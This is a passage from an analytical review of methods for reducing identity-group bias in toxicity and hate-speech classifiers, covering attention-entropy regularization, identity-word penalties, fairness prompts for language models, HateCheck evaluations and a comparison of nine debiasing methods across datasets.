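Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to stop the model from fixing on one word. In each layer, BERT rebuilds the representation of every word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text. The weights add up to 1, and entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

entropy = −Σ a × log a

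Here a is the weight on each word. In a five-word sentence, equal weights of 0.2 give an entropy of 1.61, the highest possible. If one word has a weight of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.22. Attanasio and colleagues average the entropy over the words in each layer and subtract it from the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × Σ over layers (average entropy)

The constant α sets the strength of the incentive to spread attention. In practice the incentive is weaker than the example suggests, because the method averages the weights over BERT's parallel attention units and then normalises them again. This raises the entropy of the lopsided sentence from 0.22 to 1.51, close to the maximum.

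In one example, BERT flagged a harmless post because of the word "Girl", when it should have relied on "adore" and "you". A model that has to build its representations from the whole sentence should give words like "adore" more influence. The method needs no list of identity words because its entropy term applies to every word.

The researchers trained BERT on three small sets of 4,000 to 5,100 posts and tested it on template sentences:

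| Training data | Subgroup AUC, plain | Subgroup AUC, entropy term | BPSN AUC, plain | BPSN AUC, entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 0.710 | 0.801 | 0.666 | 0.752 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.475 | 0.487 |
| Hate against several groups, English | 0.694 | 0.743 | 0.671 | 0.713 |

The English results improved clearly. In Italian, both models did slightly worse than guessing on the templates, so the small gain there means little.

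The figures can't show whether the method reduced false positives or false negatives for any one group. A low BPSN AUC normally indicates false positives and a low BNSP AUC indicates false negatives, but Attanasio and colleagues averaged each metric over all identity terms. When every term appears in the same templates, both averages measure how often a toxic sentence with one term gets a higher score than a harmless sentence with another. The two averages must therefore be equal, and they match exactly in the two misogyny sets.

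Attanasio and colleagues also report a 15% lower false negative rate, but they describe false positives as hateful posts that the model classifies as harmless, the reverse of the usual meaning. Since about 95% of the improvement came from non-hateful posts, the 15% probably refers to a drop in harmless posts wrongly flagged as hateful.

Like dropout, the entropy term also affects words that are evidence of abuse. The team's list of words on which plain BERT's attention was most concentrated included "stupid" and "shut" as well as "girls". Spreading attention can also increase an identity word's influence, because every other word's representation then draws on it. In "I am a gay man", perfectly even attention gives "gay" a fifth of the weight in each word's representation.

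Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, make a similar objection that spreading attention may expose a model to more bias if the words it already focuses on are free of stereotypes. They took trained classifiers and multiplied the raw attention scores by a constant β before the model converted them to weights. A β below 1 spreads attention and a β above 1 concentrates it. They chose the value that made predictions most stable when they swapped gender words in template sentences, with less than a 3% loss of performance. On a set of about 16,000 tweets labelled for sexism, the best β spread attention in BERT (0.5) but concentrated it in RoBERTa (4).

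This may help explain why attention entropy lowered individual unfairness in half of Wang and colleagues' cases on Jigsaw but in only a sixth on Civil Comments.

### Penalties on identity words

A more targeted method measures how much the identity words contribute to a prediction and penalises the model for that contribution:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

L_task is the ordinary loss, L_debias is the measured contribution, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose masking the word "Muslim" lowers a comment's score from 0.70 to 0.50. By this measure the word contributes 0.20, so with α = 1 the comment adds 0.20 to the loss. Counterfactual logit pairing compares a comment with a version about another group, whereas this penalty compares it with a version that names no group.

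Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used an early form of the penalty. They measured a word's importance as the average change in the raw score when they masked it, while a language model varied the neighbouring words. For each of 25 group terms, they added the square of this importance to the loss. They wanted BERT to judge the words around the term.

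They trained on 24,353 posts from Gab and tested on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the terms, which they assumed were free of hate speech. The averages over ten runs, in percent, were:

| | Hateful Gab posts caught | Precision on Gab | New York Times articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 66.8 | 69.9 | 22.2 |
| Group terms deleted | 60.1 | 67.6 | 10.2 |
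| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 9.9 |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positives on news articles, as deleting the terms did, but without missing more hateful posts. (The share caught varied by several points between runs, so the small increase could be chance.)

On Gab itself, however, the stronger penalty increased false positives. The test set had 372 hateful posts, so the published averages imply that plain BERT wrongly flagged about 107 harmless posts and the penalised model about 143. After training with the penalty, insults and words such as "poisoned" and "infection" carried more weight. Those words are rare in ordinary journalism but perhaps common in harmless Gab posts, which would explain why the benefit did not extend to Gab.

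### Tuning the penalty for fairness

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty with several measures of a word's contribution:

- **Attention:** how much weight the model's attention gives to the word.
- **Gradient:** how fast the output changes when the word's internal representation changes slightly.
- **Input × gradient:** the gradient multiplied by the representation itself.
- **Occlusion:** the change in probability when all identity words in the comment are masked.

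A fifth measure, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. This takes far more time and memory, so the study used it only for race in BERT. The study left out three other measures that are hard to build into training.

They tried α values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for most measures, and 0.01 or less for occlusion. They kept the model with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data, where fairness is 100 minus one of their four bias metrics. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and an FNR gap of 10 points scores 2 × 80 × 90 / (80 + 90) = 84.7.

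The penalties consistently and substantially reduced the FNR gap for race, gender and religion. Their other effects depended on the bias type. The accuracy gap shrank considerably for gender, individual unfairness fell for race, and all three group gaps shrank for religion. Accuracy usually changed little. The FNR gap probably had the most room to shrink, since it was between 10 and 31 points in plain BERT, while the FPR gaps for race and gender were at most half a point.

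The results for integrated gradients show how uneven the effect could be. The two versions of the penalty, L1 and L2, differ in how they combine the parts of a word's representation into one number. These are the figures for race on Civil Comments, averaged over three runs:

| | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 1.63 | 1.04 | 8.85 | 3.64 |
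| L1 penalty | 3.34 | 3.34 | 2.14 | 2.98 |
| L2 penalty | 3.42 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 2.90 |

Both versions cut the FNR gap by more than half, but they doubled the accuracy gap and more than tripled the FPR gap. A classifier that flagged more comments could show the same pattern, and ruling that out would require each group's error rates. Some entries for different metrics are also identical to two decimals, as are their accuracies, which may be a copying error.

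Wang and colleagues also selected a separate model for each metric. The model with the small FNR gap may have used α = 10, and the one with low individual unfairness α = 0.1. A website can run only one of them, and the results do not show that any single model did well on all four metrics. Selecting models this way also gave the penalties an advantage over the older methods, for which they describe no comparable search.

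Incomplete word lists can weaken the penalty, but the evidence is mixed. When Attanasio and colleagues tested Kennedy and colleagues' method on English misogyny detection, its subgroup AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.686 after they removed "women" and "woman" from the list. Plain BERT scored 0.710. Wang and colleagues reduced a list of 222 words per gender to a few pronouns and found the penalty only slightly less effective. Those pronouns probably appear in much of what people write about men and women, whereas Attanasio and colleagues had removed every listed term that occurred in their test.

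### Bias hidden from explanations

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, had used almost the same penalty to show how a developer could disguise an unfair model. Their penalty, with α = 3, was the gradient of the loss with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender or race. They retrained networks with it on four datasets on income, credit, bank marketing and criminal defendants.

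The feature then looked unimportant under six explanation methods, including some that don't use gradients. In the income data, gender's average importance rank under integrated gradients fell from about fourth to about eleventh. Accuracy usually fell by two or three points. But across ten combinations of dataset and feature, unfairness on six metrics rose in some cases and fell in others, with no consistent pattern.

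A model can give a sensitive feature little importance and still be unfair, because other features differ between groups. Dimanov and colleagues imagine a model that ignores age. It approves both of the deserving older applicants and rejects the only deserving young one, whose other details resemble those of the undeserving applicants. The approval rate for deserving people is therefore 100% in the older group and 0% in the young group. A toxicity classifier that ignores identity words can be unfair in the same way.

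A penalised model can also keep using the feature, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and gender in these records is either 0 or 1. The output can be flat around both values and still differ between them. Dimanov and colleagues found evidence of this. Their penalised models were more accurate than models trained with the feature held constant, so they must have been getting some information from it.

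The same problem could affect gradient penalties on words, because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" is a large change. Occlusion is less vulnerable to it. If masking the identity word leaves the score unchanged in both versions of a comment, the two versions must have the same score, because they become the same text once masked. That would remove the swap gap for listed words, but not necessarily the group gaps.

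Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to tuning α for fairness, whereas Dimanov and colleagues chose settings that preserved accuracy and made the feature look unimportant. This is plausible, since the penalty can make a model more or less fair, and tuning for fairness means discarding the less fair versions. But Wang and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with α tuned for accuracy, and the two studies used different data and networks.

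They also checked whether explanations could still reveal bias in BERT after they penalised its reliance on racial identity words. For each comment, they compared the measured contribution of the identity words with the change in score when those words were swapped. Occlusion and most of the gradient measures that ignore the direction of a word's effect still identified the comments with the largest changes. Attention became much less informative, especially when the penalty used attention. An auditor should therefore avoid the measure that the developer penalised.

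This answers only part of the objection, because the test concerned word swaps, while Dimanov and colleagues had mostly measured differences between groups. Even tuning for fairness may be unreliable for group gaps. When Wang and colleagues ranked their default and debiased models by group gaps on validation data, the ranking predicted the order on test data no better than chance. Differences between values of α may be larger and easier to detect, but a developer who picks the α with the smallest validation gap could still be choosing one that did well by chance.

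## Fairness instructions for prompted language models

Re-weighting, swapped copies and penalties all require training a model. People who use a general-purpose language model as a toxicity classifier usually don't train it, and often can't because it belongs to another company, so they can only change the prompt.

Adding a sentence anywhere in the prompt can change how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No". Wang and colleagues tried three additions to their yes-or-no prompt. Few-shot prompting shows the model one toxic and one harmless example for each group, for a total of four examples for race or gender and six for religion. "Fairness imagination" opens the prompt with "Imagine a world with no bias regarding race", or gender, or religion. The fairness instruction is "do not rely on stereotypes or biases regarding race to make predictions". A developer can also reword the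 definition of toxicity, for example by listing the groups it protects.

The two fairness sentences are adapted from a set of six instructions that Yuen Chen, Vethavikashini C R and colleagues wrote for *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2025). They asked models to guess the gender of people in various jobs, not to classify toxicity.

### A weaker link or a different default

Suppose a model gives comments about Muslims a raw score half a point higher than otherwise identical comments about Christians. A fairness instruction might shrink that gap, as intended. It might instead leave the gap unchanged and lower every comment's score, perhaps because a warning about prejudice makes the model more cautious about answering "Yes". Or it might raise every score, if the warning makes the model more sensitive to hateful language.

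Lowering every comment's score tends to shrink the FPR gap and widen the FNR gap, as raising the threshold does. Raising every score tends to do the opposite.

Even the swap test can mislead here, because individual unfairness compares probabilities, not raw scores. If two versions of a comment have raw scores of 0.5 and 0, their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.50. An instruction that lowers both raw scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.12. This halves the difference from 12 points to 6, although the group's name still adds 0.5 to the raw score. Wang and colleagues found that for one of their models, Qwen3-4B, the fairness instruction reduced individual unfairness more than the other prompts did, but some group gaps grew. A developer could check for a general shift by running comments that mention no group through the model with and without the instruction. If the share flagged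 changes for these comments too, the model has become stricter or laxer with everyone.

Yuen Chen and colleagues show how much the default can change. They asked questions such as "What is the nurse's gender?" about 20 jobs held mostly by women in the United States and 20 held mostly by men. The table gives the percentage of "male" answers from three models, averaged over five questions. All three are "Instruct" versions, which their developers trained further to follow instructions. The last row gives a shortened version of a longer instruction.

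| Instruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, women's jobs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, men's jobs | Mistral-7B-Instruct, women's jobs | Mistral-7B-Instruct, men's jobs | Gemma-7B-Instruct, women's jobs | Gemma-7B-Instruct, men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 97.8 | 5.8 | 91.3 | 20.5 | 100.0 |
| Imagine a world with no gender bias | 7.5 | 77.8 | 15.4 | 44.7 | 83.5 | 98.5 |
| Do not think in gender stereotypes | 13.9 | 90.9 | 9.7 | 53.5 | 13.7 | 100.0 |
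| Assume all genders are equally represented in all jobs | 2.9 | 16.4 | 3.7 | 18.3 | 42.8 | 99.3 |

When Gemma-7B-Instruct was told to imagine a world without bias, the difference between its answers about men's and women's jobs fell from 79.5 points to 15, but this was because it called almost everyone male. Telling it not to think in stereotypes made its answers about women's jobs slightly more stereotyped. Given the same instruction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a neutral or non-binary answer about 70% of the time, which many people would consider the right response to a question that can't be answered.

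The team called these experiments preliminary and warned that results for one prompt may not hold for another. The experiments do show that sentences with nearly the same meaning can have very different effects, and that an effect found in one model can reverse in another.

### Evasive answers

Guessing a stranger's gender has no correct answer, but classifying toxicity does. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to toxicity classification, the BBQ benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. In the ambiguous version, the scene doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is "Unknown". In the clear version, the scene contains enough information, and the model should name the right person.

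The methods tested for prompting a model to avoid bias included asking it to reason step by step about possible bias and attaching a short phrase to the prompt. The last column gives the bias score for clear questions (zero is ideal), and the other figures are percentages of answers.

| | Ambiguous, correct | Clear, correct | Clear, "Unknown" | Clear, wrong | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
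| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6 | 89.1 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 1.87 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, reasoning about bias | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 4.69 |
| Mistral-7B, added phrase | 90.0 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 5.8 | 3.10 |

The prompts made both models answer "Unknown" far more often, whether or not the scene gave the answer. This made them more accurate on ambiguous questions but less accurate on clear ones. The bias score leaves out "Unknown" answers, so Mistral-7B's score improved even though its accuracy on clear questions fell from 77% to 17%. Yang and colleagues saw similar evasion in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Mistral-Small-24B.

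The direction of the shift varies. Asking Llama2-7B-Chat to reconsider its answer raised its accuracy on clear questions from 44% to 55% but lowered it on ambiguous ones from 45% to 34%.

A toxicity prompt that accepts only "Yes" or "No" has no "Unknown" option, so a cautious model has to favour one of the two answers. Results with "Unknown" removed from the options give some idea of the effect. Mistral-7B got 12% of clear questions wrong without the added phrase and 30% with it. In moderation, those extra errors could be wrongly removed comments or missed abuse, depending on which answer the model treats as safe.

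Telling a model not to rely on stereotypes also assumes that it can recognise when it is doing so. Yang and colleagues tested this by showing models a question and an answer and asking whether the answer was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat labelled more than 90% of the unbiased answers as biased. Wang and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes about race had influenced its own toxicity verdicts. It flagged 86 of 4,000, but swapping the racial terms changed the scores for those 86 by an average of only 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.59 points for the verdicts it had called unbiased.

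A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better as a judge of the same verdicts. The 399 verdicts it picked out had an average swap effect of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. But a simple measure of how strongly the output depended on the racial terms did better still. The half of the verdicts that scored highest on this measure had an average swap effect of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

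*Thinking Fair and Slow* (2024) compared three kinds of prompt for making models write less biased text. The most effective explained why a particular output was biased. This suggests that a specific objection may work better than a general request for fairness, though writing text is a different task from judging it. However, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several prompting strategies, and none consistently kept models' existing biases from carrying over into their prompted answers.

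### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) studied hate speech directly, using models that were current in September 2026. (This is Wenchang Wang, who was not part of the nine-method comparison.) It used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test sentences with known labels. HateCheck includes 421 templates with identical versions for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

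DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash labeled each sentence as hateful or non-hateful and gave a brief reason. The first prompt did not define hate speech. All four models did very well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and non-hateful sentences labeled correctly) between 0.953 and 0.966.

To look for bias, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group:

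excess error = average over templates of (error for the group − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the versions about three other groups, the template adds only 0.5. Only the group's name changes within a template, so the sentence's topic and tone can't account for the result.

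The next table shows the excess false negative rate for women, in percentage points, before and after Wang and Song added a definition to the prompt. It includes 95% intervals where they report them. The last column shows the share of hateful templates whose label depended on which group the sentence named when the prompt had no definition.

| | No definition | With definition | Label depended on the group |
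|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 (4.1 to 9.6) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.5) | 6.2% |
| GLM | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | – | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful sentences about women, or about 10%. Its average miss rate for the same sentences about other groups, calculated from the gap between the two rates, was about 1.5%. Immigrants were the only other group with a clearly higher miss rate, 2.9 points above the average for other groups, also with Hy4. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers had a similar weakness in detecting abuse of women in 2021, so neither newer models nor the switch from fine-tuning to prompting has removed it.

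The models' stated reasons suggest why they missed some toxic sentences about women. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of one individual, but called the version about trans people hate speech against a group. Its reasons followed this pattern in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught others. DeepSeek's reasons did so in 9 of 16 such templates. A model's stated reason may not match the computation behind its label, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the criteria the models state.

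Some of these distinctions are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against "that woman" is weaker evidence of hatred of women. HateCheck labels "She should be killed" non-hateful because it attacks an individual. Swapping only the group term can therefore change what a sentence means, as Garg and colleagues had noted of their own word swaps. But not all the errors can be defended this way. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly concerns the whole group.

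### What a definition changes

Telling the models that women count as a protected group might improve their performance, so Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the prompt. It covers abuse of people for belonging to a protected group and lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

The excess for women fell by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The interval for Hy4 runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have helped somewhat. Both models still had a clear gap, and they gave the same kind of reason as before for most of their remaining misses. DeepSeek described a threat to murder "that woman" as violent but not aimed at her for being a woman, and labelled the same threat hateful for all six other groups.

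The definition did have an effect for immigrants, raising Hy4's excess from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the ground that immigrants weren't listed. HateCheck counts these as errors because its labels treat immigrants as a protected group, but Hy4 was following the definition. A site that writes its policy into a prompt could leave a group unprotected by omitting it from the list.

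The two results are compatible if Hy4 already treated sex as a protected characteristic but misidentified which sentences attack women as a group. A list of characteristics doesn't address that error. An instruction that did, perhaps with paired examples about women and another group, might work better, but Wang and Song tested neither examples nor a fairness instruction.

Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would not close the gap between groups either. The models output a confidence score with each label, and their average score for wrong labels did not differ systematically between groups. MiniMax's confidence score was at least 90% for 84% of its mistakes.

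The study covers short, artificial English sentences, and real abuse is messier. It tried one definition, and all four models came from Chinese developers, so the gap could be larger or smaller in models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### False positives and the make-up of a test

The results for false positives were different. Across all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared sentences built from identical templates, GLM's excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, and most other false-positive gaps also shrank towards zero.

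Much of the original gap came from the benchmark's contents. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck has such sentences for only some groups. A model that flags every slur will therefore appear biased against only those groups, even if it gives the same label to sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

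These errors still harm people who use reclaimed words, because they lose their posts, but the errors need a different remedy. An instruction to ignore stereotypes about Black people is unlikely to help a model that has trouble recognising who is using a slur and why. The evidence that other false-positive gaps disappear is weaker than the evidence on missed hate, because it comes from 96 templates, and a single template changes a group's rate by about one percentage point.

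MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to object to it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. A prompt that explained how to treat quotations might reduce the errors, but it would do little to narrow the gaps between groups, which were already very small.

*PersonaHate* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a dedicated moderation model, on 7,838 texts. The model missed 15% of the hateful texts about religion, 23% of those about gender and 27% of those about sexuality. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hateful texts caught, was 92.8% for texts about Christians and 63.5% for texts about straight people. The texts differ from group to group, so these figures reflect the rest of the text as well as the group named.

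*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". A shortage of hateful texts about gay people would make this ratio look worse, but it would not explain why Perspective flagged praise. Neither study tested whether a fairness instruction would help.

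### FairToT and the decision to intervene

If an instruction can make a model too cautious, one answer is to use it only where the model seems to be treating groups differently. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a method called FairToT that does this. It replaces the group in a sentence with a placeholder, fills the placeholder with each of several groups, and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. It then calculates a risk:

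risk = 0.5 × min(V, 0.25) / 0.25 + 0.5 × E

V is the variance of the scores across the versions of this sentence. E measures how much the effect of naming a group varies between sentences, averaged over groups. If the risk is at least 0.35, FairToT shows the model all the versions together and uses a second prompt to instruct it to check that they differ only in the group, judge the sentence without regard to the group, and give every version the same probability to within 0.02.

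In the team's example, a sentence scores 0.88 when it is about Black people, 0.69 about white people and 0.82 about immigrants, and the second prompt changes these scores to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. By the method's formula, though, this sentence would probably never have reached the second prompt. The variance of the first three scores is 0.006, which contributes about 0.01 to the risk. The average E before correction was never above 0.24 in the main experiments, which would add at most 0.12. The total of about 0.13 is well short of the 0.35 needed to trigger a correction. The scores would have to vary far more to reach it, for example with half the versions at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9.

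On a set of implicitly hateful tweets, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average variance fell from about 0.12 to about 0.0001 or less. This drop measures how well the model followed the prompt, because it was instructed to give equal scores. The second prompt also included an instruction to adjust the probabilities by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn, so that they wouldn't be identical. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, which is almost exactly what remained in most of the experiments.

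It is also unclear how much the trigger contributed. When Ren and colleagues varied the trigger from 0.25 to 0.45, the remaining variance was 0.000069 at every setting. If the method had left low-risk sentences unchanged, their original variance should have kept the average higher. Either the second prompt ran on nearly every sentence, or the averages cover only the corrected sentences.

FairToT already collects a score for every group, so a site could get equal scores with less computation by averaging that first set. In the example, each version would then score 0.80. The experiments can't show whether equal scores are better, because Ren and colleagues used only hateful sentences and did not measure accuracy. With a threshold of 0.75, the original model would have caught the sentences about Black people and immigrants, but after FairToT's correction it would have missed all three sentences.

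## One comparison of nine methods across three biases and five models

Most debiasing studies test one or two methods on their own data with their own measure of bias, so their results can't be used to rank the methods against each other. Wang and colleagues ran nine methods on the same comments and scored every model on the same four metrics. The comparison was groundwork for their main question, whether explanations of a model's output can expose or reduce bias. They used the standard methods' uneven results as part of their argument for trying explanations.

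### The set-up

Six of the methods apply to encoders: group balance, group-class balance, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), dropout, attention entropy and Causal-Debias. Wang and colleagues tested them on BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each encoder in two ways, either on comments for one bias type or on the combined comments for race, gender and religion. The other three methods add text to a prompt: few-shot examples, "fairness imagination" and the fairness instruction. They tested these on Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

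The comparison grouped comments using word lists rather than raters' labels. A comment counts as about women if it contains a word from the female list and none from the male list. This keeps the groups separate but drops every comment that compares one group with another, such as an argument about whether Christians or Muslims are treated worse.

The test sets from Civil Comments had 2,000 comments per group for race and gender and 1,000 per group for religion. Those from Jigsaw had 400, 800 and 200. (The paper lists these numbers without saying that they are per group, but the scores fit no other reading. An accuracy of 65.17% on religion is 391 comments out of 600 and can't be a whole number out of 200.)

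Both datasets come from the same collection of comments, according to Hugging Face's *CivilComments*, but the researchers' two samples differed in difficulty. Plain BERT labelled 78% of the race comments correctly in the first dataset and 86% in the second.

### BERT on Civil Comments

These are the scores for BERT when trained on one bias type at a time. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

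| | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | | | | | |
| Plain training | 78.4 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Group balance | 79.3 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Group-class balance | 78.0 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| CDA | 76.8 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.5 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.2 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
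| Causal-Debias | 78.8 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |
| **Gender** | | | | | |
| Plain training | 88.1 | 3.30 | 0.03 | 11.98 | 0.66 |
| Group balance | 87.3 | 2.80 | 1.73 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Group-class balance | 87.0 | 2.75 | 0.99 | 7.26 | 0.98 |
| CDA | 86.7 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 7.57 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 88.2 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 3.50 | 0.52 |
| Attention entropy | 87.7 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 7.11 | 0.67 |
| Causal-Debias | 86.2 | 2.65 | 0.46 | 10.67 | 0.48 |
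| **Religion** | | | | | |
| Plain training | 85.9 | 18.07 | 5.77 | 30.90 | 1.27 |
| Group balance | 86.8 | 13.53 | 11.53 | 30.31 | 2.01 |
| Group-class balance | 85.8 | 14.73 | 3.09 | 33.14 | 0.71 |
| CDA | 84.8 | 14.13 | 5.67 | 24.12 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | 85.0 | 15.67 | 5.93 | 27.16 | 1.51 |
| Attention entropy | 84.9 | 15.07 | 4.99 | 26.52 | 1.58 |
| Causal-Debias | 86.4 | 16.40 | 8.82 | 30.46 | 2.10 |

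Even before debiasing, which bias is worst depends on the metric. Race had by far the highest individual unfairness but the smallest FNR gap. Religion had the largest group gaps, and having three groups instead of two can explain only a small part of the difference.

No method improved every measure for every bias type. Dropout cut the FNR gap for gender from 11.98 to 3.50 but slightly widened the one for race. Group balance narrowed the accuracy gap for religion but doubled the FPR gap. CDA improved all four metrics for religion but lowered accuracy by about one point. For race, CDA cut individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 but raised the FPR gap from 0.50 to 5.88 and the FNR gap from 10.04 to 18.45.

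The published gaps have no sign, so they don't show which group had more errors, but their sizes suggest that with CDA one racial group had more false positives and the other more false negatives. Others have found that about a third of the comments about Black and white people in this data are toxic. If a third of the 2,000 comments about each group were toxic here, the FPR gap of 5.88 points would equal 78 harmless comments, and the FNR gap of 18.45 points would equal 123 toxic ones. The accuracy gap would then be about 10 points if the same group had more of both errors, and about 2.2 points if each group had more of one. The reported accuracy gap is 2.35 points, close to the second case.

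So BERT with CDA apparently flagged comments about one race more readily than comments about the other, whether they were harmless or abusive. The difference must come mainly from the rest of the comment, because swapping the group's name changed scores by only half a percentage point on average. Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern for gender, where the identity words and the surrounding text shifted scores in opposite directions. If that was also true of race here, plain BERT's FPR gap was tiny because two biases cancelled out, and CDA removed one of them.

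This result was more consistent than most. CDA widened the FPR gap for race in all four versions of the encoders on both datasets, and the FNR gap in seven of those eight cases. On Civil Comments, the four FPR gaps started between 0.02 and 2.84 and ended between 5.88 and 6.38.

The same assumption about toxic comments can also explain why Causal-Debias has an accuracy gap of 0.00 for race. The FPR gap of 3.90 points would be a difference of 52 misclassified harmless comments, and the FNR gap of 7.98 points a difference of 53 misclassified toxic ones. If one group has the higher FPR and the other the higher FNR, these differences almost cancel out, so accuracy is nearly the same for both groups.

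### From one dataset to the other

Causal-Debias lowered individual unfairness for gender in all four encoder versions on Civil Comments but in none on Jigsaw. For religion, it lowered individual unfairness in one version on Civil Comments and in all four on Jigsaw.

However, the effects on gender bias were too small for a website's users to notice. The reductions on Civil Comments were between 0.04 and 0.21 percentage points, and the increases on Jigsaw were between 0.05 and 0.09. The agreement among four versions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all four were evaluated on the same test.

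Larger effects also failed to carry over between datasets. Group balance widened the FPR gap for religion in all four encoder versions on Civil Comments, but on Jigsaw it narrowed the gap in three and did not change it in the fourth.

The clearest case is group-class balance in the RoBERTa trained on all three bias types. On Civil Comments, it gave one of the best results in the study, improving all four metrics for gender and religion and slightly raising accuracy. The table shows each score before and after.

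| | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil Comments** | | | |
| Accuracy gap | 2.95 → 1.70 | 2.40 → 1.10 | 13.80 → 12.73 |
| FPR gap | 2.24 → 4.43 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 9.50 → 5.08 |
| FNR gap | 13.55 → 13.65 | 7.19 → 3.24 | 33.47 → 25.90 |
| Individual unfairness | 4.14 → 4.17 | 0.95 → 0.75 | 2.35 → 1.58 |
| **Jigsaw** | | | |
| Accuracy gap | 0.50 → 2.25 | 1.75 → 1.88 | 7.00 → 10.67 |
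| FPR gap | 0.01 → 0.62 | 1.51 → 1.37 | 5.56 → 2.58 |
| FNR gap | 3.06 → 9.05 | 5.74 → 8.62 | 31.14 → 64.35 |
| Individual unfairness | 2.52 → 4.75 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.55 → 0.34 |

For race, the method widened the FPR gap on Civil Comments and made all four metrics worse on Jigsaw. For religion on Jigsaw, it doubled the FNR gap to 64.35. This gap is a sum over three groups, so a value that large means the miss rates for two of the religions differed by at least 48 points. The classifier could therefore have caught most of the abuse of one religion and missed most of the abuse of another. But individual unfairness for religion fell from 1.55 to 0.34, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have concluded that the method worked very well.

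Even before any debiasing, the choice of training comments had different effects on the two datasets. On Civil Comments, training an encoder on all three bias types together, rather than one at a time, raised its individual unfairness for every type, by 26% to 62%. On Jigsaw, the same change lowered BERT's individual unfairness for all three types and had mixed effects on RoBERTa's.

### How often each method helped

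The table shows the number of settings in which each method improved the score over plain training or the plain prompt, not counting ties. A setting is one combination of a model, a bias type and a dataset. Each encoder method has 24 settings (four encoder versions, three bias types and two datasets), and each prompt has 18.

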